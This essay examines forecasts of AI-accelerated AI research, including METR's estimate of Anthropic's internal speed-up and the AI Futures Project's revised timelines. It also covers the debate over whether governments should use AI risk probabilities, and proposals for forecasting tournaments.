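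Their most important new evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, Anthropic's internal index of test results rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has since risen by about 29 a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, progress by that estimate is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution.

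The AI Futures Project had not expected this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Less than a year earlier, the project had pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says the main reason was that the project had come to expect less help from AI in AI research. The project reversed that judgement in its November revision.

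Suppose that METR's methods would produce an estimate this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then raise the probability of a speed-up to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues went much further in their November revision, so they must have concluded that the model was wrong, not just that something unlikely had happened. That is a reasonable response to such a bad miss, but they say they could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

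The forecasters then used the same model differently, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for the superhuman researcher in these futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. The forecasters also warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

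The evidence has large gaps, partly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the 80% is acknowledged to be a guess. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also notes that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks", so it doesn't resolve the same disagreement about what test scores mean.

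*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, which depends on the crucial assumption that acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's study. Someone else could accept the study's number and still expect shortages of computing power or good research ideas to hold back further gains.

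Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he's right, the direction of the revision was predictable and the forecasters were at fault. He also worries that some of them have now overreacted.

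### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2024 essay is titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The case for this view is strong. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but nobody can count past AI catastrophes, and no tested theory predicts how often they will happen. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and the tournament found no sign that people with good short-range records share a particular view of the risk.

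Small changes in procedure can also change forecasts enormously. The median forecast of human extinction was 5% in one answer format and 1 in 15 million in another. A $1 billion safety measure that cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth would have an expected benefit of $50 billion if the original chance were 5%, but about $67,000 if it were 1 in 15 million.

Ajeya Cotra takes extinction risk from AI seriously and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about its size, but has some sympathy for their rule. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours even when they are true. Both reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, but their rules protect people from bias and bad judgement. If governments relaxed the rules, Cotra would expect vaccine bans sooner than thoughtful AI regulation.

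Cotra objects that science may be too slow this time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists agreed. AI changes much faster than that. METR ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When it tried to test late-2025 tools, participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk doing their normal work without AI.

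Governments can avoid part of this dispute by choosing measures that are worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend building technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, and tying safety rules to capabilities AI has demonstrated. This approach works less well for expensive measures such as a pause in AI development, because someone has to judge whether the danger is large enough to justify the expense, even without stating a probability.

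### A way to find out whom to trust

Cotra hopes for a scientific consensus that develops partly by "observing whose predictions turn out to be more right". To make such comparisons, Sarma and colleagues propose frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The organisers would track machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, and use each group's record to decide how much weight to give its longer-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to set that weight from short-range results.

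Such a tournament would help most if it focused on questions that people with different long-range views would answer differently. More questions about benchmark scores might only show again that both sides can extend a trend. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a more promising kind of question. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters considered what would happen if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, including how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be.

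Two people might both give AI a 40% chance of matching the researchers, but one might put the chance of acceleration at 10% if that happens and the other at 60%. Conditional questions reveal this disagreement immediately, and organisers can score the answers if AI does match the researchers.

Establishing whether long-range forecasts are credible would still take years. A decade allows only five non-overlapping rounds of two-year questions, and Sarma and colleagues accept that AI progress might outpace the project if the shortest timelines are right.

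The AI Futures Project's new forecast is for the end of 2027, which is within this range. But it depends on whether a company would rather do without its human researchers, which outsiders can't observe. Forecasters in a tournament could instead predict the rate of progress METR will find if it repeats its study of Anthropic. The tournament would also need a rule in case AI companies deliberately slow down, since the forecast assumes they won't.
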